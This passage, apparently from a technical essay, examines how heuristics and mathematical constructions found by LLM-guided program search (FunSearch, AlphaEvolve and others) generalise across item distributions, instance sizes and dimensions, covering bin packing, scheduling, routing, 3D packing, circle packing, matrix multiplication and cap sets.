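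For c12's distribution, the best settings were a = 5 and b = 24, with First Fit in the second step. This rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. For c14's distribution, a = 1 and b = 21 with Worst Fit used 0.12% fewer bins than c14, 0.15% fewer than the EoH rule and 3.39% fewer than Best Fit. Herrmann and Pallez do not mention choosing a and b on lists separate from the test lists, so the selection effect may have contributed to these margins. The 0.12% difference is best treated as a tie. However, several neighbouring settings did about as well, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice of a and b.

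The two-threshold rule is just as specialized as c12 once a and b are fixed. With a = 5 and b = 24, it also puts every item between 65 and 71 in its own bin, which uses twice as many bins as the optimum. Herrmann and Pallez, however, give its worst case as c/(c − b) times the optimum, or 1.19 for these settings. But the rule is easy to refit. Herrmann and Pallez tuned the thresholds separately for several other uniform and Weibull distributions, and the best of the three versions beat every classic and evolved rule in the comparison. All these experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop, while Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment.

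### Success on the training distribution, and an attempt to retune

The evolved rules work on the distributions they were made for. OR1 to OR4 are OR-Library sets with c12's item sizes and increasingly long lists. Sim and colleagues reproduced the original FunSearch results on these sets. They then retuned the rules' constants with irace, a standard configuration program, with a limit of 5,000 evaluations on five new lists from each rule's training distribution. The table gives average excess bins in percent.

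| Rule | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 5.81 | 6.06 | 5.37 | 4.94 |
| c12 | 5.30 | 4.19 | 3.11 | 2.47 |
| c12 after retuning | 5.71 | 6.06 | 5.54 | 5.16 |

c12 was evolved on lists as short as those in OR1, where its lead over Best Fit is half a percentage point. On OR4 its excess is half of Best Fit's. Retuning removed almost all of this advantage and left c12 behind Best Fit on the two sets with the longest lists. Either the new thresholds fitted accidents of the five lists, or irace failed to find settings as good as the original ones. The retuned rule's score on those five lists would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report it.

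Retuning made little difference to the other rules. c14 improved from 3.66% to 3.52% on Weibull lists of 1,000 items and became very slightly worse on longer ones. Over the broad benchmark collection, the effect ranged from a 2.50% loss for c12 to a 0.88% gain for c14. Sim and colleagues suggest that the rules are too specialized for tuning to help. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they tuned each rule only on the distribution it already suited. The results with two thresholds show that the strategy behind c12, at least, can be adapted to other distributions.

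### Ten rules on 6,064 instances

In their main experiment, Sim and colleagues compared five evolved rules with five classic ones on 12 datasets. The evolved rules were c12, c14, the EoH rule, a second FunSearch rule called FS2, and EoC, which came from the code-only variant of Evolution of Heuristics. The classic rules were Best Fit, First Fit, Worst Fit, Almost Worst Fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first) and Next Fit (which keeps only one bin open). Many of the datasets were designed for offline packing, where all items are known in advance, so the researchers shuffled those lists. They left out OR1 and OR2 because the rules' developers had used the same distributions for training and validation.

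They used three measures:

- average excess bins;
- Falkenauer fitness, which raises each bin's fill level to a power and averages the results, so that a full bin and a nearly empty one count for more than two half-full ones;
- the percentage of instances on which a rule used the fewest bins of all ten, with ties counting as wins.

Best Fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%, and had the best or joint best average on 10 of the 12 datasets. c12 came second, EoC fourth, and c14 last, with an average excess of 113.21%, or more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. The pattern was the same under Falkenauer fitness. On the median dataset, Best Fit won or tied 92% of the instances, EoC 50% and First Fit 18%. c14 won only one instance in the entire collection.

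The paper ranks FS2 eighth in two passages but the EoH rule eighth in its conclusion, and nothing else in the text shows which is correct.

Best Fit had the best average on all but two datasets, and those two resemble the data the winners were trained on. FS2, which evolved on bins of capacity 150, won a set with capacities between 100 and 150. EoC won the only Weibull set, although it was trained on Weibull instances with different parameters.

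c12's second place is weaker evidence of generality than it appears. Nine of the 12 datasets have capacities of 1,000 or more, where c12's highest threshold of 21 is at most about 2% of the capacity. On most of those lists it probably behaves much like First Fit, so its good rank owes little to the strategy that the search discovered.

EoC may generalize well because the last line of its code gives empty bins the lowest possible score. It therefore opens a new bin only when no open bin has room, as Best Fit and First Fit do, which prevents the kind of loss seen with c14. The result is still puzzling, since Liu and colleagues found that EoC performed far worse than the EoH rule on Weibull lists. Sim and colleagues note the conflict but do not explain it.

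A ranking over 12 datasets also depends on what benchmark libraries contain. The ranking shows that most of these rules are poor general replacements for Best Fit, but a user with one known workload would learn more from testing the rules on that workload.

### Instances made to suit each rule

To find out which lists of items favour which rule, Sim and colleagues ran a second evolutionary search, this time over the lists. It drew item sizes evenly between 20 and 100 and rearranged the items until a chosen rule used fewer bins than all nine others. They found no such lists for Next Fit, but collected 100 for each of the other rules, including Worst Fit, which is weak on the benchmarks.

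They then treated each list as a time series, reduced 209 statistical features to ten and projected the 900 lists onto a two-dimensional map. The lists won by evolved rules lie mostly apart from those won by classic rules, with some overlap in the middle. Rules evolved on Weibull lists win in a different area from rules evolved on uniform lists, and each Weibull rule wins in its own part of the map. The lists won by c12 lie in the same area as those won by Best Fit.

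The researchers also counted how often each rule came within 1% of the best result on lists that it did not win.

| Rule | Evolved instances | Benchmark instances |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 12% | 40% |
| First Fit | 9% | 20% |
| c12 | 20% | 30% |
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| EoH rule | 1% | 1.3% |
| c14 | 0% | 0.07% |

FS2 and c12 perform best on the evolved instances, which all have the item sizes these two rules were trained on. Best Fit performs best on the benchmarks, where item sizes vary widely. Sim and colleagues conclude that the two rules generalize to new orderings within their training distribution but not to other distributions. c14 did not come within 5% of the best result on any of the 800 evolved lists made for other rules.

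### Newer rules on the same two distributions

Both FunSearch distributions have since become standard benchmarks. *GigaEvo* (2025) matched FunSearch's result on uniform items and reduced the excess on Weibull items from 0.68% to 0.55%, using about 200 model calls. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) described a robustness check that varied the number of items and the capacity but drew all items from Weibull distributions. Such tests can show whether a rule still works with a different number of items or at a different scale, but they omit the changes in the distribution of item sizes on which the older rules failed.

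A broader test suggests that the problem persists with a newer language model. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) ran several search methods with GPT-5-mini, whereas the original EoH rule came from GPT-3.5. Most methods scored their candidates on five Weibull lists, and the researchers then tested the winning rules on five other distributions. On lists of 5,000 uniformly distributed items with bins of capacity 200, the new EoH rule had an excess of 5.18%, against 1.72% for Best Fit. The averages over all five distributions were 4.78% and 1.95%.

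Eight of the nine evolved rules in the comparison, including the new one from Evolution of Heuristics, did beat Best Fit on items from a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones. Longer lists also helped the evolved rules. With a capacity of 100, the new Evolution of Heuristics rule went from 6.27% excess at 1,000 items to 3.04% at 10,000, but Best Fit was still ahead at 1.61%. Liu, Figalli and colleagues had an interest in showing that the other rules fail, because they were promoting their own method for making rules more robust, but their results agree with the independent tests of the older rules.

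### What the rules were for

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, can fairly reply that c12 and c14 did what they were designed to do. They named both distributions, evolved a separate rule for each and beat Best Fit on new lists from both. They expected automatically tailored algorithms to become common practice, and a tailored rule does not have to work on other workloads. When they wrote that c12 generalizes, they meant to longer lists with the same item sizes, and their results support that claim. Sim and colleagues agree that the evolved rules clearly win on the class of instances they were trained on. Sim and colleagues' benchmark excludes c12's training distribution, so it measures only how well that rule transfers to other lists.

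This defence applies only to a user who knows the item sizes, the units and the approximate length of the lists, or who keeps a set of specialist rules and can tell which one applies, and not to someone who adopts c14 as a better Best Fit because both are rules for online bin packing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose the Weibull distribution because it resembles many real scheduling workloads, but c14 can still fail on a workload whose parameters differ. When Herrmann and Pallez tested it on a Weibull distribution with larger items, c14 performed too badly for its results to fit on the graph.

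A separate dispute concerns the word "discovery" in the FunSearch paper's title. Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented the packing rules as a discovery on an established open problem. Herrmann and Pallez object that the established problem is online packing in general, where researchers usually assume the algorithm does not know the distribution. They found no earlier work on the two specific distributions, and they think this is most likely because nobody considered them important. In their view, the rules beat Best Fit on a new and fairly easy problem, with no earlier specialized rule to compare against.

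Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that the rules offer insight. They think an interesting idea should explain why a method works, make sense without the code and help people design other methods. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited FunSearch, and they had found none that built on its packing rules. They had to study c14 as a black box, even though its code is only a few lines long.

The criticism is stronger for c14 than for the work as a whole. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already written in 2023 that the evolved rules use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave more space, which avoids small gaps that are unlikely ever to be filled. The two-threshold rule makes this idea precise. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs, and that their study fits the process the FunSearch team envisaged, in which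 people examine a program's output and extract what is useful. Their objection also concerns only bin packing, while the FunSearch paper's title also refers to its results in pure mathematics.

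## Heuristics found on small instances and run on large ones

c12 gains from lists longer than the ones behind it and loses on shorter ones. Other rules have the opposite problem, with an advantage that fades or reverses as the instances grow. This matters because most searches score much smaller instances than the ones people eventually want to solve.

### Why searches score small instances

Suppose that a search has B seconds in total, the language model needs L seconds to write a candidate, and the evaluator runs each candidate on m instances of size n. If one run takes c·n² seconds, the number of candidates the search can try is

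N = B / (L + m·c·n²)

Many scheduling rules have this running time because they pick n jobs one at a time and compare all the remaining jobs at each step. The table assumes a budget of 72 hours, with 20 seconds to write each candidate and 8 seconds to score it on 10,000 instances of 25 jobs.

| Jobs per instance | Seconds to score 10,000 instances | Candidates in 72 hours | Instances that fit into 8 seconds |
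|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 9,300 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 32 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 128 | 1,750 | 625 |
| 500 | 3,200 | 80 | 25 |

With 500 jobs per instance, a user can keep the 10,000 instances and try only 80 candidates, or keep the 9,300 candidates and score each on 25 instances. The second option raises the upper bound on the inflation of the winner's score, σ√(2 ln N)/√m for N candidates and m instances, from 0.04σ to 0.85σ. Larger instances offset some of this increase if their scores vary less, as averages over more jobs usually do.

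In *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs*, Çetinkaya, Büyüktahtakın and colleagues (2025) searched for rules that order jobs on one machine. They expected larger instances to give more general rules but allow fewer iterations, and after preliminary trials they settled on 10,000 instances of 25 jobs. Their two best rules appeared at iterations 6,841 and 8,398, so a search limited to 80 candidates would have missed both.

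But the trade-off may have been milder than they assumed. One of their runs took about 28 seconds per candidate, while the best rule it found reportedly runs on 500 jobs in under a millisecond. If the code in the search was similarly fast, scoring each candidate on 1,000 instances of 500 jobs would have added less than a second.

One compromise is to evaluate candidates in stages. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) describes a search for routing heuristics that filters out weak candidates on the smallest instances, scores the rest on small and medium ones, and keeps large ones for the final test. This saves time, but the first stage can discard a heuristic that works well only on large instances.

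### What changes as n grows

Suppose packing rule P wastes 2 bins plus 0.01 bins per item, and rule Q wastes 5 bins plus 0.001 bins per item. On 100 items, P wastes 3 bins and Q wastes 5.1, but on 1,000 items, P wastes 12 and Q wastes 6. Q is better above about 333 items, so a search that tests rules on lists of 100 would keep P, the worse rule for a user with lists of 1,000.

The same arithmetic explains why some rules improve with size. If most of the loss is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of the total as n grows, as with the bins that c14 holds open. *PathWise* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) reports results for a simple greedy knapsack rule on instances of 50 to 500 items. The rule's total value was about 0.05 below the optimum at every size, while the optimum grew from 20 to 91, so the gap shrank from 0.28% to 0.06%. A rule that takes items in order of value per unit of weight should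 behave this way, because it can go wrong only near the end, when the last few items compete for the remaining space.

An advantage that arises only at the start or end of an instance also shrinks as instances grow. The first five jobs make up a fifth of a 25-job schedule, so a search on schedules of that length favors rules that handle those jobs well, but they make up only 1% of a 500-job schedule.

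Constants can also encode the training size. Routing benchmarks often place n cities at random in a unit square. A rule that treats cities closer than 0.1 as neighbours then gives each city an average of about 1.6 neighbours when n is 50 and about 16 when n is 500. A threshold of 0.7/√n would keep the average roughly constant.

Some situations rarely occur in small instances. Gungordu and colleagues kept the knapsack's capacity at 25 when they went from 100 items to 500, with weights that average 0.5. The knapsack can hold about half the total weight of 100 items, but only about a tenth of the total weight of 500. With 500 items, a rule must mostly choose among very good items, which a rule scored on 100 items has seldom had to do.

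A test on small instances may not expose a slow program. If two rules each take a millisecond on 25 jobs, but the running time of one grows as n² and that of the other as n³, the first takes 0.4 seconds on 500 jobs and the second takes 8. A time limit that both easily meet at 25 jobs would not distinguish them.

### Scheduling rules found on 25 jobs

In the problem that Çetinkaya and colleagues studied, every job has a processing time p and a due date d. A job's tardiness is how late it finishes, or zero if it is on time, and the aim is to minimize total tardiness. The simplest classic rule, Earliest Due Date (EDD), runs the jobs in order of due date. Modified Due Date (MDD) picks the job with the smallest max(d, t + p) at each time t. Two separate searches, one starting from each rule, produced EDDC and MDDC, where the C stands for "Challenger".

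MDDC replaces p with 1.1p in the MDD formula. It then multiplies the score by 1 + ρ²/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is p divided by the sum of t and the longest remaining processing time. Finally, it adds p divided by the sum of t and the mean remaining processing time. The multiplication and the addition both favour short jobs, and their effects shrink as t grows. For a late job with p = 50, when the longest remaining job takes 100, the multiplication raises the score by 3.2 halfway through a 25-job schedule (t = 625) and by 0.2 halfway through a 500-job schedule (t = 12,500).

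The choice of first job can affect total tardiness, as an example with six jobs shows. Three jobs tie for first place under MDD. It picks one that takes 11 time units, although the other two take 10, and total tardiness comes to 144. MDDC starts with one of the shorter jobs and reaches the optimum of 141.

Çetinkaya and colleagues tested the rules on instances with 20, 100, 200 and 500 jobs, without further training. The table gives the average percentage above the optimum. The last two columns cover only one of the hardest classes of instances, in which all due dates lie between 30% and 50% of the total processing time.

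| Jobs | EDD | EDDC | MDD | MDDC | MDD, hard class | MDDC, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.61 | 12.83 | 1.86 | 1.70 | 6.00 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 59.57 | 28.12 | 1.81 | 1.52 | 5.44 | 5.23 |
| 200 | 62.98 | 52.02 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 5.40 | 5.33 |
| 500 | 127.50 | 271.75 | 48.75 | 48.40 | 5.47 | 5.38 |

MDDC's average was better than MDD's at every size, but in the hard class its lead shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.1. Most of that drop occurred between 20 and 100 jobs, as expected if the lead came mainly from the early part of the schedule. Changing the distribution of processing times from uniform to normal at 20 jobs reduced the lead in the same class much less, to 3.07 points (5.94% for MDD and 2.87% for MDDC). At 200 jobs, PSK, a more elaborate human-designed rule, was 0.01 points ahead of MDDC on average.

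The jump in the averages at 500 jobs is misleading. MDDC stays less than 8% above the optimum in five of the six classes that the paper lists separately. In the sixth, MDD, MDDC and PSK are all about 99% above the optimum, but the optimal tardiness averages only 38 time units, so a few units of extra delay produce a large percentage.

The same issue affects EDDC, whose lead over EDD shrinks and then reverses in the table. The search minimized average tardiness in time units, which gives the most weight to instances with many late jobs. EDDC does very well on those. In one such class at 500 jobs, its gap is 2.11%, compared with 65.38% for EDD. It does badly when due dates are looser. In a class with due dates between 30% and 90% of the total processing time, its gap grows from 51% at 20 jobs to 144% at 500, while EDD's grows from 48% to 81%. Multiplying each listed class's average gap by its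 average optimum suggests that EDDC's total excess tardiness at 500 jobs is still only about a twelfth of EDD's. Whether EDDC loses its advantage therefore depends on whether the user cares about total tardiness or the average percentage gap.

These results are hard to explain from the program's description. According to Çetinkaya and colleagues, EDDC sorts the jobs by due date and then checks whether to swap the last two, which would affect only the end of the schedule. No job here takes longer than 100 units, so swapping two neighbouring jobs changes total tardiness by at most 100. The search had reduced the average from about 6,400 to 4,680, so the program they tested must have done more than sort the jobs and check the last two.

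EDDC's running time also grew faster than MDDC's. From 200 to 500 jobs, MDDC's rose from 0.13 to 0.81 milliseconds, in line with n², while EDDC's rose from 0.15 to 1.90 milliseconds, closer to n³. An existing exact algorithm solved the 500-job instances to optimality in 1.13 seconds on average, so at these sizes the rules are useful only when a solution is needed in less than about a second.

### Routing and knapsack rules

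Gungordu and colleagues compared their search method, PathWise, with several others on a range of problems, including MCTS-AHD, which organizes its candidate heuristics in a search tree. Each search could evaluate 500 heuristics, and the results are averages over three runs. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through all cities, and the heuristic chooses the next city at each step. The searches scored heuristics for this problem on 64 instances of 50 cities each, and heuristics for the knapsack problem on 64 instances of 100 items each. The table shows the percentage gap to the optimum on new instances when GPT-4o-mini wrote the code.

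| Problem and rule | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities: greedy rule | 22.95 | 24.91 | 25.41 | – |
| Cities: FunSearch | 13.45 | 16.52 | 19.58 | – |
| Cities: PathWise | 9.81 | 12.76 | 14.63 | – |
| Knapsack: greedy rule | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Knapsack: FunSearch | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Knapsack: MCTS-AHD | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| Knapsack: PathWise | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

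On the travelling salesman problem, the lead over the greedy rule shrank on larger instances, from 9.5 to 5.8 points for FunSearch and from 13.1 to 10.8 for PathWise. With a better language model, GPT-5-nano at a medium reasoning level, FunSearch's lead stayed at about 12 points at all three sizes. The evolved rules also worsened far less than POMO, a neural-network solver in the same comparison, whose gap grew from 0.42% at 50 cities to 21.52% at 200.

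On the knapsack problem, FunSearch, Evolution of Heuristics and MCTS-AHD all fell behind the greedy rule at 500 items, whichever model wrote the code, though the losses were much smaller with GPT-5-nano. PathWise stayed ahead, but its lead over the greedy rule shrank from 0.03–0.08 points at 100 items to 0.01–0.04 at 500. Gungordu and colleagues argue that PathWise scales well because its average improvement over the other search methods rose from 32% to 81% over the same range, but most of that rise comes from the other methods' decline.

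A further experiment used guided local search, which repeatedly improves a complete tour and penalizes unpromising connections to escape dead ends. Four search methods evolved the rule for choosing which connections to penalize, using ten instances of 200 cities. Each method used three model settings, giving 12 results. The results beat the human-designed version most consistently at 200 cities, the size used in the search, where 11 of the 12 did better. Only five did better at 500 cities, four at 1,000 and none at 100, although the differences at 100 were only thousandths of a percentage point to about a hundredth.

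Other advantages grew with instance size. In online bin packing with a capacity of 100, PathWise's lead over Best Fit was larger at 10,000 items than at 1,000 with every model. With GPT-5-nano at medium reasoning, for instance, it rose from 1.8 to 3.2 points. Results were mixed on the orienteering problem, which asks for the most valuable set of stops within a travel budget. The searches scored candidate programs on ten instances of 50 stops, and the baseline was a standard ant-colony algorithm, which builds many routes at random and reinforces the good ones. PathWise with GPT-4o-mini collected 5.6% more value than the baseline at 50 stops and 10.3% more at 500. HSEvo, another evolutionary method, collected 2.3% more than the baseline at 50 stops but 46% less at 500, using GPT-5-nano. Each figure comes from only three runs, so one very bad program could account for much of that drop.

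Many of these leads are over weak baselines. The greedy city rule produces tours about 25% longer than the optimum, so a rule can get much worse and still beat it. Cozzuto (2026), in *Capability-Bounded Code Evolution with Large Language Models*, evolved complete solvers for delivery routes on six instances with 101 to 214 locations and tested them on five with 176 to 275. The solvers always returned valid routes, with an average gap of 18.2% to the reference solutions. A nearest-neighbour rule had a gap of 27.3%, but the Clarke–Wright rule, which merges routes where this saves the most distance, had a gap of 7.4%. The two size ranges overlap, so this result is better evidence about the choice of baseline than about the effect of size.

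### Three-dimensional packing and added constraints

Constraints can create new situations even when instance size stays the same. Quan, Sun and López-Ibáñez (*Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search*, 2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write complete programs for packing boxes into as few containers as possible. They used 20 benchmark instances for the search and 27 for testing. Of the first 20 programs, 18 failed, mostly because of coding errors or impossible placements. The researchers then supplied tested code for the geometric checks and let the model repair its programs using error reports.

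Even with this help, the search changed almost nothing except the scoring function, which ranks the boxes and their possible positions. Early programs took the largest box first. Later ones also considered wasted space, stack height and contact between surfaces, but none introduced a new overall strategy, such as building the load up in walls. Raising the time limit for evaluating a program from 10 to 60 seconds did not help.

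The best program used 440 containers on the instances it was scored on and 323 on the test instances, which is 7.6% and 15.4% more than an exact solver. Quan and colleagues read the wider gap on the test instances as a sign of overfitting. But the gap for S-GRASP, a greedy method written by people, also widened, from 6.8% to 16.1%, so the test instances may be harder for greedy methods. The program's lead over First Fit, however, fell from 11% to 2%, which does support overfitting.

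Quan and colleagues next put the evolved scoring function into a human-designed framework that generates many randomized packings and picks the best combination. The total for all 47 instances fell from 763 containers to 694.3, close to the exact solver's 689. Most of this gain came from the framework, which needed 714 containers even when it chose boxes entirely at random.

They then required every box to have full support from below, kept incompatible boxes in separate containers, or did both.

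| Constraints | Exact solver | Evolved score in the framework | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 689 | 694.3 | 0.8% |
| Full support | 693 | 700.7 | 1.1% |
| Separation | 715 | 738.0 | 3.2% |
| Both | 720 | 746.0 | 3.6% |

Requiring full support made little difference, but requiring separation reversed the result against an established method that Eley published in 2003. The evolved score needed about five fewer containers than Eley's method without constraints, but 13 more with separation. The evolved programs handle a constraint by discarding forbidden placements and scoring the rest. This works for support, which depends only on the boxes directly underneath. Under separation, the first box from one group closes the container to the other group, and a score based on shape and space probably doesn't account for that.

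## Constructions that hold for one dimension only

A mathematical construction found for one dimension may give no solution in another, whereas a packing or scheduling heuristic still returns a legal solution when the instances grow, even if it is a poor one. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593 equal, non-overlapping spheres in 11-dimensional space so that all of them touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. The result is a list of 593 vectors with 11 coordinates each, with no method for dimension 12.

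### Objects and programs

A program that builds a construction for every dimension n is far more useful than one that works for a single dimension. But an evaluator that tests only n = 11 gives the same score to a program that derives its vectors from a general principle and to one that prints 593 stored vectors.

The search-mode programs of Georgiev and colleagues lie between the two. The evaluator gives each program the best object so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by how much it improves that object. Early winners tend to explore widely and later ones to make fine adjustments, so the final object often comes from a chain of specialized programs. The last program in the chain may achieve little at another n, where it has no nearly finished object to improve.

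Some evolved programs contain separate code for particular sizes. The Tammes problem asks how to place N points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. AlphaEvolve's programs for it often handled certain small values of N case by case and used numerical optimization for the rest. They matched the proven optimum for 12 points, but for 200 points they reached a distance of 0.26082, below the best known value of 0.26099.

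### A separate record for every number of circles

Another popular test problem is to pack N circles of any size into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Eckard Specht's website Packomania lists the best known packing for each N separately. On 3 August 2026, the entry for 27 circles changed for the first time since 2011. Specht (2026), in *27 circles in a square*, gives the new sum as 2.685979. The old sum was 2.685350.

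The new packing came from a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude. According to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), the gain came from replacing two matching circles on either side of a diagonal with one larger circle on the diagonal. That change suits 27 circles, and the record for 28 is still an older packing by David Cantrell, with radii that sum to 2.737740. Adding a small circle in a gap would turn the new packing into one of 28, but to match Cantrell's sum that circle would need a radius of 0.0518, about half the average radius of the other 27. A packing this dense is unlikely to have a gap that large. Adding a circle does occasionally produce a record, as when Henrik Tallbacka extended a packing of 103 circles to 104 in September 2026, though that record stood for only five days.

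The agent's solver, unlike its packing, accepts any N. It searches only over the circles' centres, because once those are fixed, standard software can calculate the best radii exactly. The solver behind the 27-circle record matched the existing records at small N but fell up to 2.3% short at larger N, and one run with 97 circles returned no valid packing. Cognizant suggests too little computing time may explain the shortfall. A later solver, adapted to larger N, beat the published record at 21 of the 92 sizes from 2 to 93, matched it at 45 and fell short of it at 26. By early October, other people had beaten 15 of those 21 records.

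### Matrix multiplication and recursion

Some fixed-size results do extend to every size, because a theorem carries them there. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of entries. Suppose that a scheme needs only r. A matrix with n = 4^k rows and columns is also a 4×4 grid of blocks, each with n/4 rows and columns, so the same scheme can multiply the blocks. It needs r block products, and it can compute each of those from smaller blocks in the same way. After k levels the total is

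r^k = n^(log₄ r)

Padding a matrix with zeros covers the sizes in between. The scheme also adds blocks at every level, but this doesn't change the exponent as long as r is above 16.

Volker Strassen's scheme multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) notes that someone else had announced a similar result earlier, and derives a version that uses only rational numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a scheme with 47 multiplications in 2022, but it works only in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, such as arithmetic modulo 2.

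| Scheme | Multiplications | Exponent | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, two levels | 49 | 2.807 | everywhere |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 | complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | 2.792 | wherever division by 2 is possible |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | 2.777 | wherever 1 + 1 = 0 |

Multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six levels of recursion, so a scheme with 48 multiplications needs about 12% fewer in total than one with 49. Theorists have schemes with exponents below 2.4, but these are faster only for matrices far too large to occur in practice.

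The recursion has a condition that a score at n = 4 can miss. For matrices, AB and BA usually differ, so a scheme that multiplies blocks must never swap two factors. A trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 violates this condition. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

which holds for numbers because b₂a₂ = a₂b₂. The product a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so each of them serves four entries of the result. For 4×4 matrices the trick takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. An evaluator that only counted multiplications on matrices of numbers would score it level with AlphaEvolve's scheme, although it fails on blocks and gives no exponent.

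The choice of number system matters for a similar reason. Modulo 2, an unwanted term that appears twice cancels itself, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it remains and makes the result wrong. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers, but they are not essential. The trace of ABC (the sum of its diagonal entries) stays the same if U⁻¹AV replaces A, V⁻¹BW replaces B and W⁻¹CU replaces C, so every choice of invertible U, V and W turns one multiplication scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a choice that makes all of AlphaEvolve's coefficients rational. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a numerically more accurate version that still uses 48 multiplications.

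AlphaEvolve also reduced the number of multiplications for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. Reordering the three dimensions does not change the number of multiplications needed, and combining three orders gives a scheme for 84×84 matrices with 63³ multiplications. The exponent is 2.805, just below Strassen's, whereas 66 multiplications would give 2.837. The improvement for this one shape therefore also applies to matrices of every size, but it adds little to what the 4×4 schemes already achieve.

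### Cap sets and products

A cap set is a set of points in n dimensions, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero modulo 3 in every coordinate. The largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

If A is a cap set in dimension m and B is one in dimension n, appending each point of B to each point of A gives a cap set in dimension m + n, whose size is the product of the two sizes. To see why, suppose that three of the combined points add up to zero. Their A-parts also add up to zero, so they cannot all differ, because A is a cap set. If two of them are equal, the third must equal them too, because −2a = a modulo 3. The same holds for the B-parts, so the three points are identical.

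Repeating this with the 512-point set gives cap sets of 512^k points in dimension 8k, a growth rate of 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181 per dimension, compared with 2.172 for the 496-point set. But a much older set of 112 points in dimension 6 already gives a higher rate, 2.196. More elaborate product constructions had reached 2.210 in 1994 and 2.217 in 2004, and *New lower bounds for cap sets* raised the record to 2.218, the first improvement in nearly 20 years.

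Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved the growth rate to 2.220 through a separate search for a large admissible set, which is roughly a recipe for combining many small cap sets so that their union is still a cap set. A theorem converts the size of an admissible set directly into a growth rate. The search for the largest cap set in dimension 8 and the search for the best growth rate therefore needed different scores, even though both scored finite objects of a fixed size.

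The FunSearch program for cap sets also guarantees a valid result but not a good one. As in bin packing, FunSearch evolved only a priority function. A fixed greedy procedure goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a forbidden triple, so it returns a valid cap set in any dimension, whatever the priority function does. The number of points depends on the priority function, and one that does very well in dimension 8 may do badly in dimension 9.

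Similar theorems turn constructions of one fixed size into general results in other problems. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. If Δ(n) is the size of the smallest such set, Δ(n)²/n approaches a limit as n grows and never falls below it, so a single set gives an upper bound on the limit and therefore on how fast Δ(n) grows. A set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166 shows that the limit is at most 2.6571. Georgiev and colleagues lowered this bound to 2.6390 with AlphaEvolve, but only after giving it code for a known family of such sets.

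### Patterns that stop

Without a theorem, people often compute a few small cases and look for a pattern, but the pattern can fail at the next case. A classic example counts the regions inside a circle when every pair of n points on it is joined by a chord and no three chords meet at one point inside. There are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5, which suggests that the number doubles each time, but there are 31 for n = 6.

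Each chord adds one region, plus one more for each earlier chord that it crosses. Every pair of points gives a chord, and every group of four points gives one crossing, so the number of regions is

1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This happens to equal 2^(n−1) as long as n is at most 5. A program that doubles the previous value and one that uses the correct formula would therefore get identical, perfect scores on the first five cases. At n = 20 their answers are 524,288 and 5,036.

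Something similar has happened with packing circles in a square. Cantrell had found highly symmetric packings of n² circles, and all attempts to improve on them had failed. On 9 September 2026, Specht worked out how to build each of these packings from the previous one by adding circles along the edges and letting a solver adjust the result. He used this method to fill in Packomania's entries for n² circles for every n from 11 to 100. Eleven days later, Wilfred Heap found a better packing of 100 circles. By early October, packings without the symmetry had replaced Cantrell's pattern for every square number of circles from 100 to 324, but his packings were still the best known for every square number up to 81.

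The pattern still gives a legal packing at all these sizes, but it had stopped being the best known. It also holds the records for 1,444 circles and more, but probably because few people have searched there. Jean-René Denoual reported that his packings of 301 to 400 circles took about 21 hours of computing and that the time needed rises steeply with the number of circles.

### Scoring programs across many n

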